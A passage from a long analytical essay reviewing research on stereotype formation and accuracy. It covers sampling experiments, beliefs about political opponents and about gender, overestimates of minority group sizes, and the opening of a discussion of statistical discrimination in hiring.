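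Another 500 or so people saw the same partners with the results in a shuffled order, so a refusal no longer led to fewer meetings with that group. The spread was 12.8, compared with 14.3 for the exact replay and 8.8 for random partners. Shuffling preserved the unequal numbers of meetings, and most of the extra spread remained. The average estimate followed a similar pattern, falling from 80 with random partners to 75 with shuffled results and 71 in the exact replay. Denrell's mechanism, in which bad results end contact, seems to have contributed less than simply having met some groups rarely.

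The groups were the same size, but the players' choices made the samples unequal, which can produce an illusory correlation. Each player forms a private stereotype, so one ends up preferring Tufas and another Wekis. A whole society could come to share a stereotype only if something else aligned people's views, for example if they told each other their impressions.

### Warmth, competence and jobs

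People rarely think of a group as simply good or bad, and may consider one group capable but cold and another friendly but incapable. *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) extended the game to explain such combinations. About half of its 403 participants advised the mayor of the same city on 40 appointments, drawn from 20 jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. In every job, members of all four groups were suitable 90% of the time.

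A participant whose first Aima doctor does well has a reason to choose Aimas again for similar jobs, and might fill the janitors' posts with Wekis after an equally arbitrary start. Bai and colleagues compared these participants with the other half, who only watched the mayor appoint people at random. Those who chose distributed the jobs less evenly among the groups, and continued to do so when they recommended 400 more people. Their ratings of the groups' economic success and helpfulness were about 40% more widely spread, and their ratings of competence and warmth about 21% more.

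The larger figure may partly reflect accurate observation. Someone who has assigned most of the Aimas to be doctors can truthfully say that Aimas are economically successful in this city. It would be a mistake to infer that Aimas are better suited to be doctors, and the smaller difference in competence and warmth comes closer to measuring that mistake.

A follow-up with 807 participants tested several ways of getting people to explore. One was a bonus for choosing a group they had rarely recommended for that kind of job. The bonus evened out appointments nearly as much as random appointments had in the main experiment, so the original imbalance did not come from a fixed preference.

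### When choosing improves judgement

In 2020, Bott and Meiser found an apparently opposite result using the two shares that had misled people who watched a fixed sequence of results. In a further experiment with 76 participants, they let half choose which share to observe, and at which of two times of day, on each of 68 trials. Participants earned nothing from the observations and traded afterwards. The table gives the results for the time of day when most trades made a gain.

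| | Worse share | Better share | How often participants chose the better share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of a gain | 63% | 80% | |
| Estimates after a fixed sequence | 60% | 46% | 32% |
| Estimates after free search | 50% | 68% | 72% |

Free search more than doubled the rate of good choices. Activity alone does not explain this, because when participants in another experiment chose the time of day and the computer chose the share, they still preferred the worse share. Free search also didn't help at the time of day when most trades lost money, and participants had no clear preference there.

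The two lines of research disagree less than they seem to, because they compared free choice with different control conditions. In the city game, people who didn't choose saw ten members of each group, which is a fair sample. Bott and Meiser designed their passive condition to mislead participants, showing them far more results for the worse share. Participants who searched freely saw a fairly balanced sample, in which 57% of the observations in the gaining period were of the better share.

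Some shares were also better than others. People in both sets of experiments tended to return to whichever option had just given a good result. This habit leads them towards the better option when there is one, but when all the groups are equally good, it leads them to see a difference that doesn't exist. When Bott later paid participants for each observation, they returned to winning shares even more readily and still favoured the better share in the gaining period. When Bai, Fiske and Griffiths made the four groups help 10%, 30%, 50% and 90% of the time, people who chose their partners found the best group and estimated the rates more accurately, although they remained wrong about the groups they met least.

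### Allowing for how the sample arose

A false belief about a group is therefore weak evidence that someone reasons badly. Two people who follow Bayes' rule exactly can disagree about the same group because one of them had an unlucky first meeting and then avoided the group. To judge their reasoning, a researcher has to know what each of them saw, and surveys of beliefs almost never record that.

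Not every error comes from the sample, though. In the first example, the newcomers who concluded from one bad meeting that nobody in the group treats strangers well made a mistake of inference, and the Bayesian estimate of 33% corrects much of it. Bergh and Lindskog (2019), in *The Group-Motivated Sampler*, found that sampling errors and inference errors occur together. They assigned people to new groups and let them gather as much information as they liked about their own group and another. Participants nearly always began with their own group and gathered more information about it. When the experimenters made the first item favourable, participants rated their group too highly because they did not discount the unrepresentative start. Participants were also fairly accurate about the difference between the groups when their own was better, but understated it when their own was worse, which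 the researchers attributed to biased interpretation.

People need not adjust for their own reasons for stopping, because Bayes' rule gives the same estimate after one bad meeting whether a newcomer then avoided the group or left town. But a listener who hears only some of other people's experiences must also draw inferences from the missing ones, which *What you see* calls "unobserved" signals. Suppose someone asks about the group but speaks only to the 60 newcomers who had a second meeting. They report 96 good meetings out of 120, or 80%. A listener who realises that another 40 people stopped after one bad meeting can add those meetings to the total and recover the true figure of 60%.

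## Surveys that compare beliefs about groups with the facts

Surveys rarely reveal what evidence a person's belief about a group is based on, but for many beliefs the true answer is on record. If people estimate what percentage of Asian Americans finish college, a researcher can compare their estimates with census figures. This comparison measures accuracy, which Solanki and Cesario's surveys did not try to measure. It can also show whether people exaggerate the differences between groups, as the representativeness model predicts, or understate them, as theories of noise and shrinkage predict.

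### Two ways to measure accuracy

The simpler measure is the discrepancy, the distance between the believed figure and the true one. The other measure is the correlation between believed and true figures across several traits or groups. The two measures can give opposite results. In this invented example, three people estimate how two towns differ on five traits. Each figure is the percentage in the first town minus the percentage in the second.

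| Trait | True difference | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes | −6 | −12 | −3 | 4 |
| Owns a dog | −2 | −4 | −1 | 8 |
| Cycles to work | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Plays a sport | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Sings in a choir | 8 | 16 | 4 | 18 |
| Correlation with the truth | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average error, in points | | 4.2 | 2.1 | 10 |

Ann doubles every difference and Ben halves it. Cara adds ten points to each, so she believes that smoking and owning a dog are more common in the first town when they are less common there. All three people's estimates correlate perfectly with the real differences. So a high correlation doesn't show whether people exaggerate or understate differences, or even whether they know which group has more of a trait.

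Researchers must also choose whether to test people's average beliefs or each person's own beliefs. A teacher might ask 30 students to estimate the college graduation rates of five demographic groups. The teacher could correlate the class's average estimates with the official rates to measure the accuracy of the shared stereotype, or correlate each student's estimates separately to measure the accuracy of that student's personal stereotype. Averaging cancels many individual errors, so shared stereotypes usually look more accurate than personal ones.

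### Jussim's case for accuracy

According to Jussim's essay for SPSP, more than 50 studies have measured how accurate stereotypes are. Nearly all the correlations between shared stereotypes and the facts are above 0.5, as are about half of those for personal stereotypes. Fewer than 5% of effects in social psychology are that large. In *Why did a major paper ignore evidence about gender stereotypes?*, published in Nautilus, Jussim writes that this finding is an exception to the replication crisis, in which many well-known psychology results did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments.

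The reviews he summarises also give separate figures for different kinds of group. The table shows the percentage of correlations above 0.5 in studies that had a suitable standard, such as census data or a representative sample.

| Stereotypes about | Shared | Personal |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 94% | 58% |
| Race | 95% | 18% |
| Political affiliation | 100% | 33% |
| Other groups, such as occupations | 96% | 63% |
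| National character | 43% | No data |

Shared stereotypes are very accurate, except those about national character. Personal stereotypes are less accurate, especially those about race. The comparison with other effects in social psychology also favours shared stereotypes, because they are averages over many people, while most of those effects concern individuals.

Besides correlations, Jussim looks at how far people's estimates are from the truth. He counts an estimate as accurate if it is within 10 percentage points, partly accurate if it is 10 to 20 points off, and inaccurate beyond that. He and his colleagues found 34 studies of racial, ethnic and gender stereotypes. In those that allowed this test, accurate judgements were the largest of the three categories among shared judgements, and often the majority. Where people were wrong, they more often understated the differences between groups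 than exaggerated them. This suggests that psychologists who defined stereotypes as exaggerations were wrong even about the usual direction of the error.

A later review by Alice Eagly and Judith Hall, covering 57 studies published between 1975 and 2021, supports much of this for gender. *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people correctly judged which sex was higher on a trait in 85% of 673 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.77 for shared stereotypes and 0.54 for personal ones.

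If people's errors were independent, averaging the answers of 30 people would raise a correlation of 0.54 to about 0.96. The observed correlation for averaged answers is only 0.77, which suggests that people share many of their errors, although errors in the measures of the true differences would also reduce it.

### Objections and replies

Any definition of "accurate" needs a cut-off. Quillette's *Stereotypes are often harmful and accurate* (2018) points out that requiring a hit rate of 100% is too strict and 3% probably too lenient, but that choosing a level in between is hard. Jussim's limit of 10 points is generous when traits are rare or groups are similar. In the earlier example about older people in Florida and the United States, mild representativeness moved each estimate by less than six points, so both estimates would count as accurate even though the believed difference between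 the two populations tripled.

The correlation also depends on which traits the researcher chooses. Suppose that the true differences between men and women on five traits are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 points, and someone estimates them as 1, −2, 2, −2 and 1. The correlation is zero. If the researcher adds a question about beards, for which the true difference and the estimate are both 40 points, the correlation rises to 0.99. Jussim can reply that many laboratories have found high correlations, for many groups and over several decades. A peculiarity of one list of traits is therefore unlikely to explain them, but they could still be inflated if researchers everywhere tend to include obvious differences.

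There is no census of traits such as kindness, so researchers often compare stereotypes with how people describe themselves. This can make a stereotype look less or more accurate than it is. People may rate themselves against others in their own group. Someone of average punctuality for their country might then choose the middle of the scale wherever they live, which would hide a real difference between a very punctual country and others. But women who have absorbed the idea that women are caring may also describe themselves that way, and their answers would then look like independent evidence for the stereotype.

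The choice of measure matters most for stereotypes about national character. Researchers have given personality questionnaires to thousands of people around the world, and the correlations between nations' reputations and their average answers are around zero. Stereotypes were much more accurate in a study that measured behaviour instead. Jussim accepts national character as an exception to his general conclusion and says it is unclear why the results conflict. But if self-reports are too poor to refute these stereotypes, they are also weak support for stereotypes about men's and women's personalities. The evidence is more secure where researchers used official records.

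Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian raised a different objection, that most stereotypes are generic beliefs, like "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which people accept even though few mosquitoes carry it. In his essay, Jussim replies that they give no evidence of how many stereotypes are of this kind, or of what people mean by them. Someone can agree that Alaska is cold without thinking that every day there is cold. He also argues that people must have some idea of the frequencies, because their estimates are related to the true figures.

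This evidence is good against the claim that people know nothing about frequencies. It is weaker against the possibility that people, like Janice in the dialogue about gay men, know the frequencies but don't use them when they meet someone.

Jussim says psychologists commit the "processistic fallacy" when they demonstrate a process that could produce false beliefs, such as illusory correlation, and conclude without checking that ordinary stereotypes are false. The same criticism applies to anyone who draws that conclusion from the experiments with invented groups. Those experiments show how a false stereotype can arise, but finding out how often real stereotypes are false requires comparing them with the facts. Jussim grants that a belief that all members of a group have some trait is almost certainly wrong.

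### Beliefs about political opponents

Politics is the other exception that Jussim accepts. Americans usually know the direction in which the parties' supporters differ on an issue, but they exaggerate the size of the difference. Bordalo and colleagues used this exaggeration to test their representativeness model outside the laboratory.

Their laboratory results had been mixed. The T-shirt study was one of a series with more than 1,000 participants. Across that series, making a less common colour or other feature distinctive of a group raised the share of participants who called that feature the most common by about 9 percentage points. Another set of studies asked which of two groups had the higher average on some quantity. Distinctive high values shifted answers in the expected direction in only three of five samples, and the pooled effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Where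 the effects appeared, they followed a real difference between the groups, because the distinctive feature was more common in one than in the other.

Bordalo and colleagues took their political data from two surveys. In the first, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered 45 moral questions on a scale from 1 to 6. Some gave their own views and others guessed those of a typical liberal or conservative. The second was the American National Election Survey, which had more than 20,000 respondents between 1964 and 2012. Bordalo and colleagues used ten of its issues, rated on a scale from 1 to 7, and several of these appeared in many years. In 109 of 111 comparisons, respondents overestimated the difference between the two sides, by an average of 0.62 points.

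The election survey asked people where the parties stood, but their answers were compared with the views of ordinary liberals and conservatives. Party politicians may be further apart than voters, which could explain some of the apparent exaggeration. But the moral questions were about typical people, so this can't explain the exaggeration there, which was slightly larger (0.66 points, against 0.59 in the election survey).

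The errors also depended on whether a group's most distinctive answers were its most common ones. One question asked how relevant it is to right and wrong that someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person. Conservatives' average answer was 4.21, but respondents guessed 3.15. The answers that most distinguished conservatives from liberals, such as "not at all relevant", were not conservatives' most common answers. For the statement that it can never be right to kill a human being, the most distinctive answer was also the most common, and the guess was off by 0.09.

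If people exaggerate differences in averages, their belief about one group should depend on the other group as well. A simplified version of the model gives:

believed average of G = (1 + γ) × true average of G − γ × true average of the other group

Here γ (gamma) measures the exaggeration. Across both surveys, the estimated weights for beliefs about conservatives were 0.96 on conservatives' own average and −0.58 on liberals' average. So if two issues had the same conservative average but liberals were a point further left on one, respondents typically placed conservatives 0.58 points further right on that issue. For beliefs about liberals, the weights were 0.73 on liberals' own average and −0.25 on conservatives' average.

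The negative weights are good evidence that people judge each side by contrast with the other. But they don't exactly match the formula, in which the weights add up to 1. Under the formula, if both sides stood a full point further right on one issue than on another, respondents should have placed both a full point further right. The estimated weights imply that they placed conservatives only 0.38 points further right and liberals 0.48. Respondents therefore exaggerated the distance between the sides while understating how much both sides' views vary from issue to issue, which is what shrinkage predicts.

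The same equations imply that respondents would see a gap of almost half a point between liberals and conservatives on an issue where both groups had the same average answer, near the middle of the scale. This fits the model only if the two groups' answers differ in some other way, so part of the exaggeration may come from a general assumption that liberals and conservatives disagree.

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applied the same ratio test to the positions that language models such as GPT-4 attributed to the two parties. It found that the models often exaggerated those positions more than human respondents did.

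### Who belongs to each party

Americans also make large errors about what sort of people support each party. Ahler and Sood (2017) surveyed 1,000 of them in March 2015 for *The Parties in our Heads*. The last column of the table shows what the noise formula gives if people misread three cases in ten.

| Group | True share | Average estimate | Noise formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are Black | 23.9% | 41.9% | 39.6% |
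| Democrats in a union | 10.5% | 39.3% | 34.2% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 8.7% | 28.7% | 33.5% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6.3% | 31.7% | 32.5% |
| Republicans from the South | 35.7% | 40.4% | 44.3% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34.3% | 41.6% | 43.7% |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 21.3% | 39.1% | 38.5% |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 | 2.2% | 38.2% | 30.9% |

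Ahler and Sood attribute these errors to representativeness. The stereotypes they asked about have some basis, since Black Americans make up a larger share of Democrats than of Republicans, and the wealthy make up a larger share of Republicans. But every true share is below 50%, so shrinkage towards the middle of the scale would also make people overestimate all eight. The noise formula is off by only about three points on average, although a misreading rate of three in ten is high. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) offer another explanation for overestimates of small groups, that people notice and remember members of minorities because they are rare.

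Another experiment separates the explanations better. Some participants had to divide a party's supporters into categories that added up to 100%, such as age groups. They thought 45% of Republicans were 65 or over and 16% were under 40, when the true figures are 21% and 33%. Shrinkage that affects two categories equally can bring their estimates closer together, but it can't reverse their order, as happened here. Participants also underestimated the share of Republicans who earn less than $50,000 (19%, against a true 41%). Only 51 people answered the questions about Republicans in this form, but the errors are large.

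Ahler and Sood found evidence against some simpler explanations for these errors. Paying participants extra for answers within five points of the truth didn't make them more accurate, so they were probably not exaggerating to express dislike of a party. Telling participants how common each group is among all American adults didn't improve their accuracy, and their estimates rose. In the main survey, people who followed politics most closely made the largest errors about seven of the eight groups. If the errors came from having seen too little evidence, these people should have done better. The errors may come from political news, which shows distinctive supporters more often than ordinary ones, but Ahler and Sood didn't test that directly.

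People revise these mistaken beliefs when given evidence. Partisans who learned the true composition of the other party then saw its supporters as less extreme.

### Men's and women's abilities

In beliefs about ability, exaggeration and compression can hide each other. For *Beliefs about Gender*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,056 participants at three American universities. Each participant answered multiple-choice questions in four or six of twelve categories, such as mathematics, cars and Disney films, and then estimated their own score and a partner's. Men scored significantly higher in seven categories and women in two.

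The gap between men's and women's estimates of their own scores was often close to the true gap, but stereotypes may still have affected the estimates. Participants overestimated their scores on hard questions, and the categories in which women did badly were often hard for them. This overestimation therefore raised women's confidence in the same categories where a stereotype would lower it.

The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effects of difficulty and stereotypes. In a category where men do 5 percentage points better, they estimate that stereotypes lower a woman's belief in her own chance of answering correctly by 2.2 to 2.5 points, for a given level of ability. For a man's belief about himself, the estimates range from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.1. Together, these changes widen the believed gap by 2.0 to 3.6 points. If difficulty had first reduced the believed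 gap from 5 points to 3, stereotypes would widen it to between 5.0 and 6.6 points, which is close to the truth even though both effects are errors. The estimates depend on the assumption that difficulty and stereotypes affect beliefs independently, which the researchers describe as an approximation.

These errors were mostly in the same direction as the true differences in performance. Verbal skill was an exception. Participants thought that women generally know more about it, but the men in the experiment scored higher. The belief could still be right about the wider population. In a game where pairs had to decide whose answer to submit, knowing a partner's gender should have helped, but if anything it lowered their scores.

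A study of beliefs about men and women may also find more exaggeration if it tests only famous stereotypes than if it tests a broader list. The stereotypes that come to mind first probably concern the traits on which people think the sexes differ most, and the largest believed differences are likely to include the largest overestimates.

### Where people exaggerate and where they understate

The psychologist David Schneider, whom Bordalo and colleagues quote, summarised the accuracy research by saying that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate", but there are some patterns in the results. People consistently exaggerate political differences, and the evidence suggests they tend to exaggerate age differences too. Many studies of beliefs about race and gender found them roughly correct, while the others found both exaggeration and underestimation.

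Whether people exaggerate or understate gender differences depends on the area. In Eagly and Hall's review, people understated the differences between men and women in cognitive ability, occupations and academic performance, and exaggerated them in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. An older study, *Perceived versus meta-analytic effect sizes* (1994), compared beliefs with pooled research on actual differences. Participants were more likely to be right or to understate a difference than to exaggerate it. *Tears or Fears?* reports that they exaggerated the difference for only two of the 17 characteristics in that study, aggression and verbal ability.

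The type of evidence may explain part of this division. Researchers can check beliefs about occupations and grades against records, but they usually have to rely on self-reports for personality and attitudes. If women compare themselves mainly with women and men with men, self-reports will understate the real differences, and an accurate belief will look like an exaggeration. This can't explain Ahler and Sood's results, because income and age don't depend on whom people compare themselves with.

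Motives may also matter. Jussim and his colleagues suggest that people who value equality may understate real differences between demographic groups. Few people feel a similar duty to make Democrats and Republicans seem alike. Representativeness may also have a stronger effect in politics, because each American party has one obvious rival and people who think about one party are likely to contrast it with the other. Both explanations fit the pattern, and the surveys were not designed to distinguish between them.

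Neither representativeness nor shrinkage that affects both groups equally can explain beliefs that reverse a true difference. *Tears or Fears?* describes a study in which students thought that men got better grades in stereotypically masculine subjects, although women did. The students may have been thinking of how many men choose those subjects rather than how well men do in them.

Seeing who does which job may similarly shape people's beliefs about character. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) describes a cross-national comparison in which the stereotype that women are more caring than men was stronger where women were more concentrated in occupations such as teaching. This supports the argument of Eagly, one of the researchers, that the stereotype responds to something real. It doesn't establish that women's characters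 differ more from men's in those nations, because the same women might seem less caring if they worked in other jobs.

Researchers can separate some of these errors by asking for two estimates. *The misperception of Asian subgroup representation in STEM* found that Americans misjudge how many people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics belong to groups such as Chinese or Filipino Americans. The researchers also compared each estimate with the same person's estimate of the group's share of the population. For example, someone might think a group makes up 10% of scientists and 5% of the population, when the true figures are 4% and 1%. Both estimates are far too high, but the person believes the group is twice as common among scientists as in the population, when it is four times as common.

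## Surveys of how large people think groups are

A group's share of the population is a base rate, so mistakes about it can affect other judgements. For example, if a group makes up 12% of adults, and 20% of its members and 10% of all adults have some trait, then its members are 24% of the people with the trait. Someone who knows both trait rates but thinks the group makes up 41% of adults would conclude that its members are 82% of the people with the trait. Someone who makes the same mistake but knows the 24% and the 10% would conclude that only 6% of the group's members have the trait. If the trait is undesirable, the mistake makes the group look much worse than it is in the first case and much better in the second.

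### What Americans guess

An error of that size is realistic. In January 2022 the polling company YouGov asked two representative samples of 1,000 American adults to guess the size of 43 groups. The last column of the table comes from a formula explained below.

| Group | True share | Average estimate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 0.6% | 21% | 22% |
| Muslim | 1% | 27% | 24% |
| Jewish | 2% | 30% | 27% |
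| Asian | 6% | 29% | 33% |
| Left-handed | 10–12% | 34% | 37% |
| Black | 12% | 41% | 38% |
| Married | 51% | 55% | 50% |
| Christian | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| At least a high school degree | 89% | 65% | 63% |

People greatly overestimated the size of small groups, underestimated the size of large ones, and were most accurate about groups that make up about half of all adults. They still had a fair idea of which groups were larger.

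However, the estimates are incoherent. In YouGov's figures, the average guesses for the shares of adults who are White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American add up to 195%, while the true shares add up to 100%. Far too few people belong to more than one of these groups to explain the difference. Averaging doesn't explain it either, because if each person's five answers had added up to about 100%, the averages would have too.

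The averages also make the typical answer look less accurate than it was. Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, points out that the median guess was 12% for transgender people and 20% for Muslims.

### Pulling an uncertain estimate towards a prior

Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017) argue in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* that even a person with an accurate impression of every group would make errors like these. Someone who has met almost no Cambodian Americans might reasonably suspect that their own experience is unrepresentative, and so guess a higher figure than it suggests. Someone whose acquaintances are nearly all Christians has the same reason to guess a lower figure for Christians than their experience suggests. The researchers call this form of shrinkage uncertainty-based rescaling.

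Their model adds that people think about proportions as log odds, the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, the distance from 50% to 20% is about the same as the distance from 20% to 6%. The estimate is a weighted average of what the person perceives and what they expect of groups in general:

log odds of estimate = w × log odds of perceived share + (1 − w) × log odds of prior

The weight w runs from 0, for someone who relies entirely on the prior, to 1, for someone who ignores it. The formula can also be written without logarithms:

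estimated odds = (perceived odds)^w × (prior odds)^(1 − w)

Suppose a person correctly perceives that a group makes up 1% of the population, has a prior of 50%, and gives the two equal weight. The perceived odds are 1 to 99 and the prior odds are 1 to 1. Raising 1/99 to the power of one half gives odds of about 1 to 10, so the estimate is about 9%. Averaging the two percentages directly would give 25.5%.

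Bayes' rule gives this formula if the person's prior and the errors in their impressions both follow bell curves on the log-odds scale. The weight then works like the reliability of a test score, and should be higher for people who know more about group sizes.

The last column of the table uses a weight of one quarter and a prior of 50%, and it comes within five percentage points of every average. Those values suit the YouGov data but have no independent support, so the fit is only mild evidence for the model. Navarro shows that a much cruder process could produce similar averages. If half of the respondents knew the answer and the rest picked a number at random between 0 and 100, the average for a group of 1% would be 25.5%, although almost nobody would believe the group was that size. Navarro calls this theory "too silly to be real", and the medians in the data rule it out, because under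 this theory the median answer would be almost exactly right. But some mixture of knowledge, hedging and wild guessing could easily produce the same average.

Whether the hedging is sensible depends on the prior. Landy and colleagues defend a prior of 50% because every group has a complement, such as non-Asian Americans for Asian Americans, so the average of all proportions must be 50%. They concede that people may hear more often about prominent minorities. Someone asked about a small religion can reasonably expect a low answer, and if they give half the weight to a prior of 10%, a true share of 1% becomes an estimate of about 3%. The 195% total is another reason to doubt the 50% prior, since a Bayesian who considered the five racial groups together would start from shares that add up to roughly 100%, and would not pull each one separately towards one half.

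### Testing the model across countries

Landy and colleagues first applied the model to two large surveys. In one, 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated the sizes of groups in their own country. In the other, 38,339 people in 20 European countries estimated the share of the population born abroad. The errors were in the expected direction for 95 of 98 items in the first survey and for 19 of 20 countries in the second. The estimates typically differed from the true figures by 17 percentage points in the first survey and 9 in the second, and from the model's predictions by 6 and 5 points respectively.

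The model was fitted to the same answers it was judged on, which helps explain the improvement. The remaining errors are more informative. In every country in the first survey, people overestimated the number of immigrants, in some cases eightfold, but most of these estimates were lower than the model predicts for groups of that size. This would be surprising if people overestimated immigrants because they feared them, since they overestimated other small groups more.

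In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. Rescaling accounted for much of the systematic error and did far better than explanations based on attitudes to particular groups. People made the same errors about categories with no political meaning, such as Americans who have a valid passport or own a washing machine.

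The results for passports and washing machines are strong evidence against prejudice as the main cause, but weaker evidence against the idea that people notice whatever is rare, since left-handers are rare too.

### Threat, contact and the news

YouGov tested whether fear leads people to overestimate the size of minority groups by comparing members' estimates with everyone else's. If it does, members should be more accurate about their own group. But Black respondents thought on average that 52% of American adults are Black, while other respondents said 39%. First-generation immigrants estimated their own share at 40% and non-immigrants at 31%, when the true figure is 14%. Contact fits these differences better than fear does, because people who judge a group's size from the people they know will give a higher figure if they know many of its members.

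Threat may still contribute. In six studies described in The Conversation, social psychologists found that people exaggerate the presence of groups whose values seem to threaten their own. These studies don't establish how much of the error in national surveys comes from threat. Landy and colleagues consider a link between threat and high estimates ambiguous, because people who feel threatened by a group may also be less certain of its size, and uncertainty alone would raise their estimates.

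Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, asked 866 Americans about the share of people of colour in their neighbourhood, city, state and country. They counted an answer as an overestimate if it was more than 1.1 times the census figure. More than 40% of respondents overestimated the share in their neighbourhood and city, and more than half did so for their state and the country. White respondents who had people of colour in their social circle overestimated more often for their neighbourhood and city, but contact made little difference to their national estimates. Those who saw more news about people of colour overestimated more often, especially at the national level, although people who frequently followed the news overestimated less often.

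This pattern makes sense if people judge their neighbourhood from acquaintances and the nation from the media. But people are also less certain about the nation than about their own street, so rescaling could produce part of it. The very small p-values are also a poor guide to whether a new survey would find the same differences, because Eminente and colleagues resampled each group's answers 1,000 times and ran their significance tests on the resampled results. Drawing more resamples would have made the same differences look even more significant.

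### Minorities that stand out

The rival account places the error earlier, in what people notice and remember. *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups in perception and memory* (Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues, 2022) argues that members of minorities attract attention because they are uncommon, so people overestimate how many they saw. The evidence comes from 12 experiments with 942 participants.

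Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are* (2022) describes experiments in which participants looked at 20 grids of 100 photographs, each for two seconds, and then estimated the percentages of Black and White faces.

| True share of Black faces | White participants' estimate | Black participants' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 43.2% | 43.4% |
| 45% | 58.9% | 56.2% |

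The estimates for 25% don't favour either account. With the weight and prior that suit the YouGov survey, the rescaling formula gives 43.2%. But with those values it turns 45% into 49%, and no weight could take the estimate above 50% unless the prior was above 50% too. Kardosh and Sklar present this as their first test in their February 2026 letter about the work of Guay and colleagues, since nobody should expect a minority to be a majority. If participants gave their perceptions the same weight in both cases, the formula would need a prior of about 77% to produce both sets of estimates, and a prior that high is hard to believe for Black faces in America.

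Their other test compares two minorities of the same size. Participants overestimated a 25% share of Black faces by more than a 25% share of White faces. The formula gives both groups the same estimate unless people have a higher prior for Black faces. Kardosh and Sklar think a higher prior is implausible and attribute the difference to the attention that minorities attract.

More than three years before that letter, Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) had offered a simpler explanation for that difference in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*. The photographs had a white background, against which darker faces are easier to see. They repeated the experiment with 199 people, in versions with white and black backgrounds, and found that the asymmetry between Black and White faces depended on the background. In further experiments with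 195 people, they replaced the faces with dark and light grey discs and found the same pattern, which knowledge about minorities could not have caused because discs belong to no social group.

This criticism doesn't affect most of the salience account. Gayet and colleagues accept that people overestimate whatever is rare in a display, such as a few blue marbles among many red ones. They object to the further claim that a group's minority status in society adds to the error. Kardosh, Sklar and Hassin (2022) defended that claim in *Reply to Gayet et al.*, and their preregistered replication again found a larger error for Black minorities than for White ones. The 2026 letter cites the replication but doesn't discuss the background, and the replication doesn't rule out a visual cause that may be present in both studies.

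The estimates above 50% are therefore better evidence against pure rescaling, although dark faces might have raised those too because they are easy to notice. Guay and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the letter. The disagreement is small, because Kardosh and Sklar accept that both processes probably contribute. They give the example of Americans who live east of the Mississippi. Nothing about these people attracts attention, so rescaling is the more likely cause of any error in estimating their number.

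### False answers and false beliefs

Someone who says that 27% of Americans are Muslim gives a wrong answer but may not believe it in the ordinary sense. In *Misinformed?*, Guay (2021) found that the political misperceptions people report in surveys are four times as likely to be uncertain guesses as firm beliefs. According to Navarro, respondents who write 50% often mean that they have no idea, and those who write 20% may mean only that the group is small.

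In spring 2025, YouGov tested whether people simply struggle with percentages. Half of its 3,906 respondents read that 3% of American adults is about 7.8 million people, roughly the number who live in Washington State, and that 20% is one in five. Their estimates fell for nearly every group. The estimates became more accurate for transgender people and gun owners but less accurate for pet owners and car owners, and total error rose. The explanation probably didn't teach respondents to translate their beliefs into numbers. Both of its examples were small percentages, which may have led people to give lower answers.

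Researchers have also corrected people's estimates to see whether their opinions change. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over 11 years, in which accurate information lowered people's estimates of the immigrant population but hardly affected their attitudes to immigration. YouGov's respondents likewise barely changed their views on gun control or on which bathrooms transgender people may use. These results are what one would expect if the original numbers were guesses on which no other opinions depended, or if people sincerely believed the numbers but based their opinions on other things. In one of the face experiments, however, participants who learned the true share of the minority were more supportive of policies to promote diversity than those who relied on their own impressions.

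Some errors do look like false beliefs. Navarro fitted a line to the YouGov averages to find the items on which people were further from the truth than the general pattern predicts. Respondents thought that 54% of Americans own a gun, when 32% do. A pull towards 50% can't explain this error, because it wouldn't move an estimate from 32% to above 50%. Respondents also thought that 50% had read a book in the past year, when 77% had. Obesity stood out too, but many people may define it differently from doctors. Fitting a line would miss an error that affected all minorities, because the line would shift with it.

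An inflated estimate of a minority's size is therefore weak evidence of a specific false belief about that minority, and even weaker evidence of hostility. Much of the error is a response to uncertainty. But that response is hard to call sensible, because the answers imply that the average American belongs to nearly two racial groups, and the face experiments suggest that people also misjudge what they have just seen.

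Landy and colleagues leave open whether people act on the percentage they would state or on the impression behind it, so it is unclear how much the errors distort other judgements. If estimates shift towards the prior only when people have to name a figure, someone who tells a pollster 41% may still make everyday judgements as though the group were much smaller.

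## Records of decisions in hiring and bail

Employers and judges act on their beliefs about groups, whereas survey respondents can guess a group's size or abilities without consequences. Economists have used records of hiring and bail decisions to study how people treat members of different groups outside the laboratory. The records are hard to interpret because a decision depends on what people want as well as on what they believe.

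### Discrimination from correct beliefs

Economists define discrimination as treating otherwise identical people differently because of their group. In the 1950s, Gary Becker attributed it to employers who dislike a group and would rather not hire its members, however productive they are. Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) showed that employers who dislike no group may discriminate too. If they can't observe how productive an applicant is, and productivity differs between groups, the applicant's group is evidence of their productivity. Economists call discrimination based on such evidence statistical discrimination.

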